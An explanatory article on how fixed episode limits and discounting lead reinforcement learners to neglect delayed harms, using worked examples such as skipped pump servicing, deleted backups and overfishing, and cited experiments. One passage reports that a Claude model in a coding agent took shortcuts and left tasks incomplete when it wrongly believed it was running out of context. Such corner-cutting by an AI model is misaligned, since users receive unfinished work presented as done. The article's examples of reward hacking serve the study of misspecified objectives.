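# How episode limits and discounting cut off the consequences a reinforcement learner values

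## How a reinforcement learner comes to value an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favor the actions that higher rewards followed, without being shown the correct one. Researchers have used the method on board games, simulated robots and, more recently, language models. Training is usually divided into episodes, in which the program interacts with its surroundings for a while before they are reset for the next episode. Rewards after the end of an episode normally do not count, and rewards late in an episode often count for less than early ones. A bad consequence that comes after the episode ends, or so late that its weight is almost zero, may therefore have no effect on what the program learns.

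### States, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step t, the agent receives the state Sₜ, a description of the situation, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment supplies a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s.

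A step has no fixed duration. It may be a tenth of a second for a robot's motor, one command for a program that works in a terminal, or a season for a fishery. Delay in the mathematics is measured in steps, so a consequence a hundred steps away may be ten seconds or a century away.

In this setup, only reward marks an outcome as good or bad. A penalty is a negative reward that someone has to write into the reward function. If a robot knocks over and breaks a vase, and the reward function has no term for vases, the robot treats the breakage like any other change of state.

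An episode is one run of interaction, from a starting state until it stops and resets. How one episode ends does not affect how the next one starts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a conversation with a chatbot as an example of an episode with no fixed length, since both the chatbot's choices and the person's replies affect when it ends. Some tasks, such as running a chemical plant, have no natural end.

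What the learner tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step of the episode. The sum runs forward only. Suppose a four-step episode yields rewards of 0, 3, −1 and 2. The second action earned the 3, and its return is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. The third action's return is −1 + 2 = 1, because the 3 came before it. Each return is therefore the next reward plus the return from the next step, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Gₜ₊₁, a small identity on which a good deal of the learning machinery rests. Most practical versions also multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step of delay. Setting γ = 1 leaves every reward at full weight and keeps the arithmetic simple.

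A return describes one run, and a value function gives the return to expect on average. The value of a state, v_π(s), is the expected return from s for an agent that follows policy π. The value of an action, q_π(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. An action can earn no immediate reward and still lead to a more valuable state. For example, a factory earns nothing on a day it shuts down for servicing, but its state afterwards may be worth more than its state before.

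### A shortcut with a late bill

Suppose that in some state an agent can choose between a careful action, which gives a reward of 0 and has no later effect, and a shortcut. The shortcut gives an immediate reward Rₜ₊₁ = b = 1, but it also causes a penalty, a reward of −c that arrives D steps after the first. For which D and c does the learner still prefer the shortcut? "Prefer" here means only that the learner's estimate is higher for the shortcut than for the careful action, or that training raises the probability of taking the shortcut.

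If the return counts every reward in full, the shortcut is worth 1 − c and the careful action 0. The shortcut wins when c is below 1, and D makes no difference whatever. A cutoff changes this by changing the weight of the cost. Write w(D) for the weight that the return gives to a reward D steps after the payment, relative to the payment itself. The shortcut then wins when

w(D) · c < b

A loss with a weight of 0.1 must exceed 10 to outweigh a gain of 1 with full weight, and a loss with a weight of 0 can never outweigh it. A fixed time limit drops the weight from 1 to 0 in a single step, while a discount factor reduces it gradually.

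Skipped maintenance is the most direct example of the pattern. A controller skips a day's servicing of a pump and gains a day's output. Forty days later the bearing fails, so D = 40 if a step is a day. The sensors may well detect the wear before then.

Suppose a software agent deletes an old backup to free disk space. The deletion does no harm unless somebody later tries to restore the backup, so here c has to be an expected cost. If the chance that anyone needs the copy is 1 in 50, and its absence would then cost 200, c is 4. The delay before any harm occurs is also uncertain.

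Overfishing reduces catches over many seasons. For example, a boat takes an extra load worth 1 this season, and the smaller stock reduces the catch by 0.3 in each of the next ten seasons, a total loss of 3. Each season's loss has its own delay, so the condition becomes w(1)c₁ + w(2)c₂ + … < b. If the return covers only the first three of those seasons, it includes a loss of 0.9, and overfishing has a net value of 0.1.

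*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple version of this case, called the "Last Moment problem". An agent in state A can stay there for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 for every step it spends there. In the terms used above, b is 1, and a penalty of 1 arrives at D = 1, D = 2, and so on until the episode stops.

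### Learning from estimates: Q-learning

The learner is not given q_π, so it has to estimate action values from experience or improve its policy without them.

Q-learning takes the first course. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action whose estimate is highest. After each step, in which action A in state S brought reward R and led to state S′, it adjusts one estimate:

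Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The target of the update is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. Using that estimate in place of the rewards the learner has not yet seen is called bootstrapping. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target. When an episode reaches a true end, there is no next state, so the value added to the reward is zero by definition.

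The shortcut shows how a late penalty propagates under this rule. Let c = 5 and D = 3. The shortcut leads from the starting state through states 1, 2 and 3, where the agent can only wait. It receives the penalty on the step out of state 3. All estimates begin at 0, with α = 1 and γ = 1.

| After run | Shortcut | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
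| 3 | 1 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

For three runs the shortcut looks like a clear gain, although the learner receives the full penalty every time. The penalty moves back through the value estimates by one state per run and reaches the decision on the fourth. In general this takes D + 1 runs, and more with a smaller step size. Variants that add up n actual rewards before using an estimate move the penalty back by up to n states at a time.

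The table also assumes that the agent can tell the states after the shortcut from the states after the careful action. In the backup example, it may not be able to. If the agent observes running jobs and open requests but not backups, both actions lead to what looks like the same state. With a small step size, the estimate for that shared state settles near −5p, where p is the share of visits that follow a deletion. The shortcut's value is then about 1 − 5p and the careful action's about −5p. The shortcut is ahead by 1 whatever p is, and it would still be ahead by 1 if the penalty were 5,000. The learner therefore keeps deleting backups, even though the return counts the damage in full, with no time limit or discounting.

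### Learning from whole returns: policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the method changes them so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, waits until the episode is over and then makes this update for each action taken:

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

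The gradient ∇ ln π is the direction in parameter space that most raises the log-probability of the action just taken. The return Gₜ sets the size and sign of the update along that direction, so a negative return makes the action less likely.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter and initially chooses the shortcut with probability 0.5, and let α = 0.1. If the return includes the penalty of 5, then G = −4 and one update after taking the shortcut lowers that probability to 0.45. If the return omits the penalty, then G = 1 and the update raises the probability to about 0.51. The careful action has a return of 0 and causes no change, so repeated updates keep moving the probability in the same direction.

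REINFORCE uses the complete return, so it is unaffected when the states along the way look alike. Pardo and colleagues make this point about a related problem, in which estimates leak between states that differ only in the time remaining. The leak affects Q-learning but not REINFORCE. However, complete returns are noisy. In the backup example, 49 out of 50 runs that take the shortcut end with a return of +1, and one ends with −199. The average is −3, so training does discourage deletion in the long run, but nearly every individual run encourages it. Murphy describes this high variance as the main drawback of the approach, against the advantage that it provably reaches at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning with approximate estimates may diverge. A common remedy is to learn a value function as well and credit an action only with the difference between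 its return and the expected return. These "actor-critic" methods often bootstrap too, so the two families overlap in practice.

In both families, a consequence can affect what the agent learns about the action that caused it only through reward. The Q-learning update uses a reward and an estimate, which started as an arbitrary number that earlier rewards have since overwritten. The REINFORCE update uses a sum of rewards. If the pump fails and no reward reflects the failure, it affects neither update. In Q-learning, the reward can come from a different run, because an estimate learned in longer runs can carry a penalty into the updates for a run that stopped early.

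Model-based methods learn to predict the environment and then plan with those predictions. The model may well predict the broken pump, but the planner still ranks its plans by predicted reward. Either a designer supplied the reward function used for this ranking, or the learner fitted it to rewards it had recorded.

### Objective, learned values and the agent's concerns

Researchers speak freely of what an agent is trying to do. Pardo and colleagues, for instance, write of tasks with a built-in time limit that "the objective of the agent does not go beyond the time limit". This correctly describes the formula for the objective, but it is easily misread as a claim about what the agent has learned, or even what it wants. Those claims each need separate evidence.

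The objective is the expected return as the designer wrote it, including any cutoff. Anyone can work out its implications on paper. If the return leaves out the harm caused by a missing backup, then deleting the backup is the optimal action, and a learner that settles on it has made no error. Murphy uses the term reward hacking for cases like this, in which a misspecified reward function lets the agent maximize the reward without doing what the user wanted.

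Learned values are estimates at the end of a finite amount of training, and they can miss a cost that the objective counts. The shared state in the backup example is one way for this to happen. Rarity is another. If a skipped service leads to failure once in 10,000 runs and the learner trains on 1,000, the chance that it never meets a failure is about 90 percent, and its estimate will then contain no failure at all, however ruinous one would be. Q-learning also has a bias of its own, because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates and so tends to pick out the ones that err on the high side. A late cost can look smaller than it is when it lies beyond a state with many untested options. (A pure policy gradient learner may hold no value estimates. What training leaves behind there is a set of action probabilities, and the same gap can open between those and the objective.)

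What the trained agent cares about is the hardest of these to determine, and for simple learners the question hardly makes sense. A lookup table with a number for each action does not care about anything. If a system can represent backups, restores and the people who rely on them, we can ask which of these, if any, guide its choices, particularly in situations that training never included. We cannot answer this from returns alone. One agent might delete a backup because it gives no weight to next month's users, and another because it never learned what a backup is for, but their returns in training would be identical. And if the shortcut was never available during training, an agent that would take it and an agent that would refuse it have earned the same rewards.

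## Fixed time limits: costs after the last step count for nothing

Many training setups stop every episode after a fixed number of steps T, whatever state the agent is in. The return then runs only as far as the last reward:

G_{t:T} = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t−1) R_T

Pardo and colleagues use this formula for tasks in which performance matters only over a fixed period. The sum has a finite number of terms, so it stays finite even when γ = 1 and every reward up to step T has full weight. It excludes all rewards after step T.

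Take the shortcut again, with its gain b and its penalty c, and let k be the step on which the gain arrives. The penalty arrives on step k + D. With γ = 1, its weight is

w(D) = 1 if k + D ≤ T, and w(D) = 0 if k + D > T

A penalty on step T counts in full. One step later it counts for nothing.

### How many actions escape their cost

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the agent takes the shortcut on step k, picked uniformly at random from 1 to T. The penalty comes D steps later, so it arrives within the episode only if k is at most T − D. The agent therefore avoids the penalty with probability D/T, or always if D is at least T.

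The neglected pump fails after 40 days. In a 400-day episode, the return therefore leaves out the failure if the controller skips servicing during the last 40 days, which are 10 percent of the episode. In a 100-day episode, the share is 40 percent. In a 30-day episode, the return leaves out every failure caused during the episode, so skipping the service on any day increases the return.

D/T is the fraction of the episode that is unprotected, and an agent may well take the shortcut more or less often than that. If disks tend to fill up late in an episode, most deletions of old backups will happen in the last D steps. An agent that can observe the current time step can also delay deletions until then.

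When a cost is spread over many steps, the return omits whatever part falls after the last step. In the fishing example, the extra load gains 1, and with n seasons left after the current one, the return includes a loss of 0.3n, up to the full 3. Overfishing therefore increases the return when n is 3 or less, that is, in the last four seasons of every episode.

A fishery model in *Playing games against nature* (2012) shows the same effect. The optimal policy for a 33-year horizon takes a large harvest in the final year, because leaving fish that are still profitable to catch would add nothing to the objective. The study compares this policy with a "rolling horizon", in which each year's harvest is planned as if 33 years still lay ahead. This removes the large final harvest, but the rolling plan is suboptimal under the original 33-year objective because it leaves fish in the sea that have no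 value under that objective.

### The Last Moment problem, step by step

In the Last Moment problem, the agent cannot undo its jump from state A to state B, so only the timing of the jump matters.

Let T = 10 and γ = 1. A jump on step k earns 1 and then costs 1 on each of the 10 − k steps that remain, so its return is k − 9. We can find the best policy by working backward from the end:

| Steps left, including this one | Return from jumping now | Return from staying now and acting optimally later |
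|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | −8 | 1 |

On the last step, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0. One step earlier, a jump would earn 1 and then lose it on the last step, while staying keeps the final jump available. Staying is also better at every earlier step. An agent that knows the remaining time therefore waits for nine steps and jumps on the tenth, for a return of 1.

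If the process continued for another 100 steps, the agent would spend all of them in B, and its total would be 1 − 100 = −99. An agent that never jumped would end with 0.

As with the deleted backup, this policy is optimal for the stated objective, so a better algorithm or longer training would only make the agent find it more reliably. Raising T to 110 would not help either, because the agent would then jump on step 110. The designer would have to change what happens at the cutoff, for instance by penalizing the agent for the state it leaves behind or by adding an estimate of the rewards still to come.

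### Risk near the deadline

Pardo and colleagues found a similar last-moment move in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Its episode ends early if its body drops below 0.7 meters. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method, on episodes of 300 steps, or roughly two seconds of simulated time. The version that received the remaining time as an input learned to dive forward just before the cutoff, which they call a "photo finish". If the simulation had continued, the dive would generally have ended in a fall.

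For most of the episode, a fall greatly reduces the agent's total reward, because it ends the run and the agent misses the rewards from all the remaining steps. On the last few steps, there is almost no reward left to lose, so a fall makes little difference to the total even if the designer gives no reward for falling.

The Queue of Cars task makes the same trade-off easy to calculate. A car starts nine slots from an exit, behind a slow queue. A safe action advances it one slot with probability 0.5. A dangerous action, overtaking, advances it with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit.

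Suppose the car is one slot away and γ = 1. With one step left, the agent should overtake, because overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait first, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because a collision would now also remove the second chance. If the car is two slots away with two steps left, it must advance on both steps, and overtaking first is better again, at 0.64 against 0.40 for waiting first.

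The PPO agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risks in this way. The agent without it could learn only a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and it learned different suboptimal mixtures with different random seeds. A collision in this task has no penalty of its own and only removes the chance of a later reward, so it doesn't reduce the agent's total reward when the exit is already out of reach.

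These demonstrations date from 2018 and use small, artificial tasks. They show that ordinary learning algorithms find the end-of-episode behavior that the formula favors, but they don't show how often practical systems get an opportunity for it.

### When the agent cannot observe the clock

All of these strategies depend on time-awareness, meaning that the agent's input includes the remaining time or something from which the agent can infer it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies that ignore the time are typically enough if the rules never change and the horizon is infinite. With a cutoff, they may not be enough. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that optimal behavior near the end may mean maximizing reward over the few steps that remain, which can call for a different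 action than the same state would earlier in the episode.

Training software does not always show the agent how much time is left. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the standard time limit in Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, is not part of the agent's observations. The same page says it is essential to add the remaining time to the state for tasks with a built-in limit, and the library has a wrapper that adds the current time step.

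Without a clock, the learner can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, so it averages over them. Suppose an agent in the Last Moment problem explores by jumping equally often on each of the ten steps. The returns range from −8 to 1 and average −3.5. The agent uses this average as its estimate for a jump at any step, including the last, when the true return is 1, so it stays in A. The penalties from early jumps have lowered its estimate for late ones, and it behaves as though what happens after the cutoff mattered.

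Rewards can distort values in the same way. In another task by Pardo and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, and an episode lasts three steps. The time-aware agent stays put if it cannot reach a goal in time. The agent that cannot see the time left always heads for the nearest goal, even when the goal is out of reach, and takes the penalty for each move. It does this because values learned with more time left have spread to cells where they no longer apply.

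### Is hiding the clock a safeguard?

If an agent does harm only because it knows that the episode is about to end, a simple precaution against this Last Moment problem may be to keep the agent from knowing when the end is near.

Averaging limits what this can achieve. If the agent tries the shortcut equally often on every step, its estimate includes the penalty in a share 1 − D/T of cases. The shortcut looks profitable to an agent without a clock when

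(1 − D/T) · c < b

and if it looks profitable, it looks profitable on every step. For the pump, let skipping a service gain 1, let the failure cost 5, and assume that each skip adds its own failure 40 days later:

| Episode length | Average penalty in the estimate | With a clock, skips servicing | Without a clock, skips servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 3.00 | on the last 40 days | never |
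| 45 days | 0.56 | on the last 40 days | every day |
| 30 days | 0 | every day | every day |

Hiding the clock from the controller works in the first case. In the second it makes the result slightly worse, because the controller now also skips servicing on the first five days, when the return would have included the full cost of the failure. In the third it changes nothing, because the controller never receives the penalty. Hiding the clock therefore works only if much of the damage appears within the episode.

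The agent may also infer how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues mention observations that correlate with time, such as the distance a robot has covered. If the limit never varies, the agent can work out the remaining time from the elapsed time, and an agent with memory can count the steps itself.

Experiments show that an agent can learn to track time even without a clock or memory. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) showed agents two signals separated by a random interval of 10 to 100 video frames, and rewarded them for waiting equally long before moving their gaze to a target. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, became almost perfectly accurate and could handle intervals it had not seen in training. An agent without this memory also learned the task, though more slowly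 and less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path after the first signal, so the position of its gaze on the screen showed how much time had passed.

In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a simple kitchen where soup cooks for a fixed time, with no explicit information about time in the observations or the reward function. Recurrent agents with enough memory succeeded at the timing tasks, while the agent without memory had only limited success, so hiding the clock may work better against some agent designs than others. Good timing helped the agents in both studies earn reward, but it would also help any agent that can profit from a last-minute jump.

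Developers also have an ordinary reason to tell the agent how much time remains, because it can help the agent learn. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, and the version with it learned better and more stably. Without discounting (γ = 1), the version that lacked this input often diverged.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an option that gives its Claude language models a running countdown of tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write, so that they can pace themselves and finish in good order. Models can also misjudge how much room they have left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that, in the company's coding agent Devin, Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to expect its context window, the text it can process at once, to run out. It did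 so even with plenty of room left, and consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also reports that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early, and adds that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Neither company traces the behavior to time limits in training, so it is evidence only that an apparent deadline can change what a model does.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language-model negotiators handled limits on the number of turns well but did poorly with real-time deadlines that the experimenters stated only once. A short reminder on every turn that the deadline was approaching, without a number, had a stronger effect than a numeric countdown. Models also differ in how they respond to a last step they know about. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*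 (2026) covers 25 models in ten-round games. Some switched to defecting in the final round, while others mostly kept cooperating even though no one could punish defection any more.

Ending episodes at a random step is more robust than hiding a fixed limit. If every step has the same probability p of ending the episode, counting the steps taken so far doesn't help the agent predict how many are left. A cost D steps away then falls within the episode with probability (1 − p)^D. With p = 0.01 and D = 40, that is about 67 percent at any point in the episode. No action is certain to escape its cost, but the cost's expected weight still falls with each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates an old result that an endless discounted problem is equivalent to one that stops at a random time, so a random time limit replaces the sudden drop at step T with the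 gradual decline of a discount factor.

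## Discount factors: how fast the weight of a later cost shrinks

A random time limit makes late costs fade because the episode may be over before they arrive. A discount factor makes them fade without stopping anything. In the shortcut, the penalty has a weight of w(D) = γ^D relative to the payment, with one factor of γ for each step of delay. The shortcut therefore wins when

γ^D · c < b

Solving for D gives the delay beyond which the shortcut pays:

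D > ln(c/b) / ln(1/γ)

If c is smaller than b, the shortcut wins at any delay, as it would without discounting. For larger penalties, the threshold in steps is roughly:

| Penalty relative to gain (c/b) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 10 | 22 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 100 | 44 | 458 | 4,603 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 687 | 6,904 |
| 1,000,000 | 131 | 1,375 | 13,809 |

In the pump example, skipping a service gains 1 and causes a failure that costs 5 forty days later. At γ = 0.99, the failure has a weight of 0.67 and counts for 3.3, so the controller services the pump. At γ = 0.9, the weight is 0.015 and the failure counts for 0.07, so the controller skips the service every day. The controller's choice changes at a γ of about 0.96.

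In each column of the table, a tenfold increase in severity adds the same number of steps. At γ = 0.99 it adds 229, so a harm ten times worse has no more influence on the choice if it comes 229 steps later. The delay needed to keep a harm from changing the choice grows only with the logarithm of its severity. To outweigh a gain of 1, a harm D steps away must have a severity of more than γ^(−D), which grows exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps away must be about 23,000 times as large as the gain, and a harm 2,000 steps away more than 500 million times as large.

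### The effective horizon

Under discounting no step has a weight of exactly zero, so anyone who wants to state how far ahead a learner looks has to pick a weight small enough to ignore. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, does this with the ε-effective horizon. Write Γₜ for the total weight of all rewards from step t on. The horizon is the smallest number of steps k that leaves at most a share ε of that weight beyond it:

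Hₜ(ε) = min{k : Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε}

With a constant discount factor, the ratio is γ^k, so the horizon is ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ), rounded up. This is the threshold formula with ε in place of b/c. At γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps hold 99 percent of the weight, and a penalty 100 times the gain stops deterring the agent when it is delayed by the same 459 steps.

Other definitions give different numbers for the same γ. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, counts how many initial steps hold half of the total weight, which is 69 at γ = 0.99. He also uses 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps, which many papers call the planning horizon. An agent with this horizon does not ignore a cost 100 steps away, because that cost still has a weight of 0.37.

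Hutter also points out that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, a horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Similarly, for any γ below 1, the optimal policy takes the shortcut if the penalty comes late enough, however large the penalty is. To choose γ well, a designer therefore needs some idea of how late the costs will come.

### Permanent damage

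Some damage continues indefinitely. If a fish stock collapses for good, the boat loses part of its catch every season from then on. Suppose a loss of c per step begins D steps after the payment and never ends. Its discounted total is

γ^D · c + γ^(D+1) · c + … = γ^D · c / (1 − γ)

A permanent loss of c per step therefore counts as much as a single loss of c/(1 − γ) on the step it begins, which is 10c at γ = 0.9 and 100c at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a loss that lasts forever counts only about 1 percent more than one that lasts 459 steps.

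The sum also limits how much future losses can count. Leike assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can lose at most 1 on any step. At γ = 0.99, losing the full reward on every step forever, starting 459 steps from now, counts for 0.99, which is less than one extra reward of 1 today. With bounded rewards, any given gain has a delay beyond which no damage can deter the agent from taking it.

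In the Last Moment problem without a time limit, the agent gets a reward of 1 for jumping and a penalty of 1 on every later step, so the return from jumping is 1 − γ/(1 − γ). If γ is below 1/2, this return is positive and the agent jumps at once, because waiting would only shrink it. If γ is above 1/2, the agent never jumps. Practitioners rarely use a discount factor below 1/2, but the threshold rises with the size of the reward. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to 99, so a reward of 100 would make the agent jump despite the endless penalties.

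### How long a step lasts

Discounting is applied per step, so the time it spans depends on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 times as large as an immediate gain no longer outweighs that gain if it comes more than 458 steps later. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Pardo and colleagues equate a million steps with two hours, so a step lasts about seven milliseconds and 458 steps take a little over three seconds. The same number of steps takes 15 months for a controller that acts once a day and four and a half centuries for a fishery with one season a year.

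Changing the length of a step therefore changes the horizon, even if γ stays the same. Suppose the pump's controller moves from daily to hourly decisions and keeps γ = 0.99. The failure is now 960 steps away instead of 40, and its weight drops from 0.67 to 0.00006. The controller starts to skip servicing, although the pump and the penalty haven't changed. To keep the old horizon, the designer would have to replace γ with its 24th root, about 0.9996.

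### Why practitioners discount anyway

The usual reasons for discounting have little to do with whether later costs matter. One is that an endless series of rewards may have an infinite sum. A policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step would both have infinite return, so the learner could not rank them. Leike therefore allows only discount functions whose weights have a finite sum. A fixed time limit removes this problem, though Pardo and colleagues note that practitioners often keep γ below 1 even then.

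Discounting also makes learning converge faster. If a learner knows how the environment works and repeatedly recomputes every state's value from the values of the next states, each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting that error to 1 percent of its initial size takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. These are the numbers from the threshold table, rounded up, because γ shrinks old errors with each pass just as it shrinks the weight of a penalty with each step of delay.

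Long returns are also noisy. If each reward has independent noise with variance σ², an undiscounted return over 2,000 steps has a variance of 2,000σ². With γ = 0.99, the variance never exceeds σ²/(1 − γ²), or about 50σ², however long the episode. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, measured the effect by running a fixed policy 20 times from the same starting state. Without discounting, the variance of the return rose drastically with episode length, while at γ = 0.99 it stayed relatively low. However, discounting shrinks all late rewards, so it removes the variance caused by rare, late failures along with the noise.

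The case for discounting is strongest when data are scarce. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) distinguish the γ the algorithm uses from the γ the designer uses to judge the result. They prove that, for a common family of bootstrapping methods, lowering the algorithm's γ is equivalent to keeping it high and penalizing large value estimates, once the rewards and step size are rescaled. This penalty acts as a regularizer by keeping the learner from relying on extreme estimates based on only a few observations.

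Because of this equivalence, a designer who leaves γ at 0.99 but penalizes large estimates has in effect lowered γ. The penalty shrinks the estimate a little at every state between the current one and a late cost. If the penalty is λ times the square of the estimate, the effective discount factor is 0.99/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.05 this is 0.9, and a cost 100 times the gain stops outweighing it after 44 steps instead of 458. The learner may therefore discount late costs more heavily than the γ in its configuration file suggests.

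*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds a similar trade-off for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. In the paper's bounds, raising γ reduces the bias from a short horizon but increases the error from scarce data. The best γ is an intermediate value, which is lower when the dataset is small or patchy.

Partial observation can also favor a short horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 small random problems with ten states each, then merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. As more states were merged, the γ needed for the best available policy tended to fall, and when all ten looked the same, γ = 0 was sufficient. The deleted backup fits this pattern, since a higher γ does not help a bootstrapping learner that cannot see backups. But the short horizon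 is sufficient there only in the sense that the agent could not have done better with what it saw, and the restore still fails.

### When a shorter horizon earns more

Even when a designer cares about the undiscounted total, training with a discount often works better in experiments. Amit and colleagues trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored the final policies on undiscounted return, over 1,000 new episodes for each of 20 random seeds. Values of γ around 0.99 did best with the full 200,000 steps, and the best γ was generally lower with less data. The size of the effect varied a good deal between tasks, and an ordinary penalty on the network's weights sometimes worked as well or better. These robots mostly receive reward steadily as they move, so a short horizon does little harm.

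In Lefebvre and Durand's version of CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the longest horizon (γ = 0.98) worked best with perfect sensors, but a shorter one could do better with slightly noisy sensors. The agents failed at every γ when the sensors were very noisy.

Li and colleagues built tasks in which a short horizon should lower performance. A simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. In one version, TimedTSP, each zone has its own deadline, and missing one ends the episode. Even in this version, standard PPO reached a higher undiscounted return when trained with discounting, because training without it was unstable.

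The researchers then modified PPO to learn the variance of the return as well as its mean, which made training at γ = 1 much more stable. They also tried a two-level agent, in which one policy picks the next zone without discounting and another steers the robot there. The results on TimedTSP were:

| Agent | Undiscounted return | Return discounted at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, trained at γ = 0.99 | 14.15 | 1.12 |
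| Modified PPO, trained at γ = 1 | 16.19 | 0.67 |
| Two-level agent, γ = 1 for the choice of zones | 21.95 | 0.91 |

Of the three agents, the discounted one did best on the objective it had trained on but worst on the one the researchers wanted. One layout, which started with two zones about to expire, shows why. The discounted agent went to the nearest zone first, and most of its runs soon failed. The modified agent went straight to the expiring zones in every run.

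TimedTSP is good evidence that discounting can make a trained agent neglect a large late loss, and that better algorithms can reduce the need to discount. I don't think the results show that γ = 1 is better in general, because on the other two tasks the modified agent did about as well as discounted PPO, and discounted PPO usually needed less experience.

### Learning several horizons at once

A learner can use more than one γ. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained one network to estimate action values for many discount factors at once. This often improved the scores of a strong Atari-playing agent, even when the agent still chose its actions using the values for a single γ.

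In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) describe an agent that keeps a separate table of values for each γ and uses a small network to weight the tables according to the current state. The best single horizon, measured as 1/(1 − γ), differed across their three grid tasks: 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards, 32 to 512 for reaching a goal past lava, and about 128 for a task with a large prize that later disappears. When the tasks followed one another, the agent adapted to each and collected the disappearing prize with every random seed. It was less reliable at collecting the small rewards that remained, and with several seeds it favored horizons that were not the best for the task. The method has so far been run only with lookup tables.

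One of their examples also shows that a higher γ does not always make an agent more careful. The agent can take 10 at once, or choose a branch that yields 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.2 declines it because it discounts the gain too heavily, and an agent with γ = 0.9 declines it because it weights the loss almost as heavily as the gain. At γ = 0.5, the loss gets only half the weight of the gain, so the branch is worth 12.5 and the agent takes it. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 would therefore make the agent choose the harmful branch.

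### Hyperbolic discounting

A different curve could preserve more of the weight of distant costs. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), and the shortcut then wins when

D > (c/b − 1) / k

The longest delay at which a penalty still deters the agent now grows in proportion to the penalty's severity. With k = 0.01, the first step of delay reduces the penalty's weight by about as much as it does at γ = 0.99, but a penalty 100 times the gain can arrive up to 9,900 steps later and still deter the agent, instead of 458.

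Fedus and colleagues explain both curves in terms of survival. A known, constant chance of surviving each step gives ordinary discounting, just as a random time limit does. If the agent is unsure how dangerous its environment is, long survival suggests that the danger is low, so the expected weight falls more slowly. One particular probability distribution over the level of danger gives exactly the hyperbolic curve. This is a sensible argument for discounting rewards that the agent must be present to collect, but a poor one for discounting damage, since a burst pump floods the building whether or not the controller is still running.

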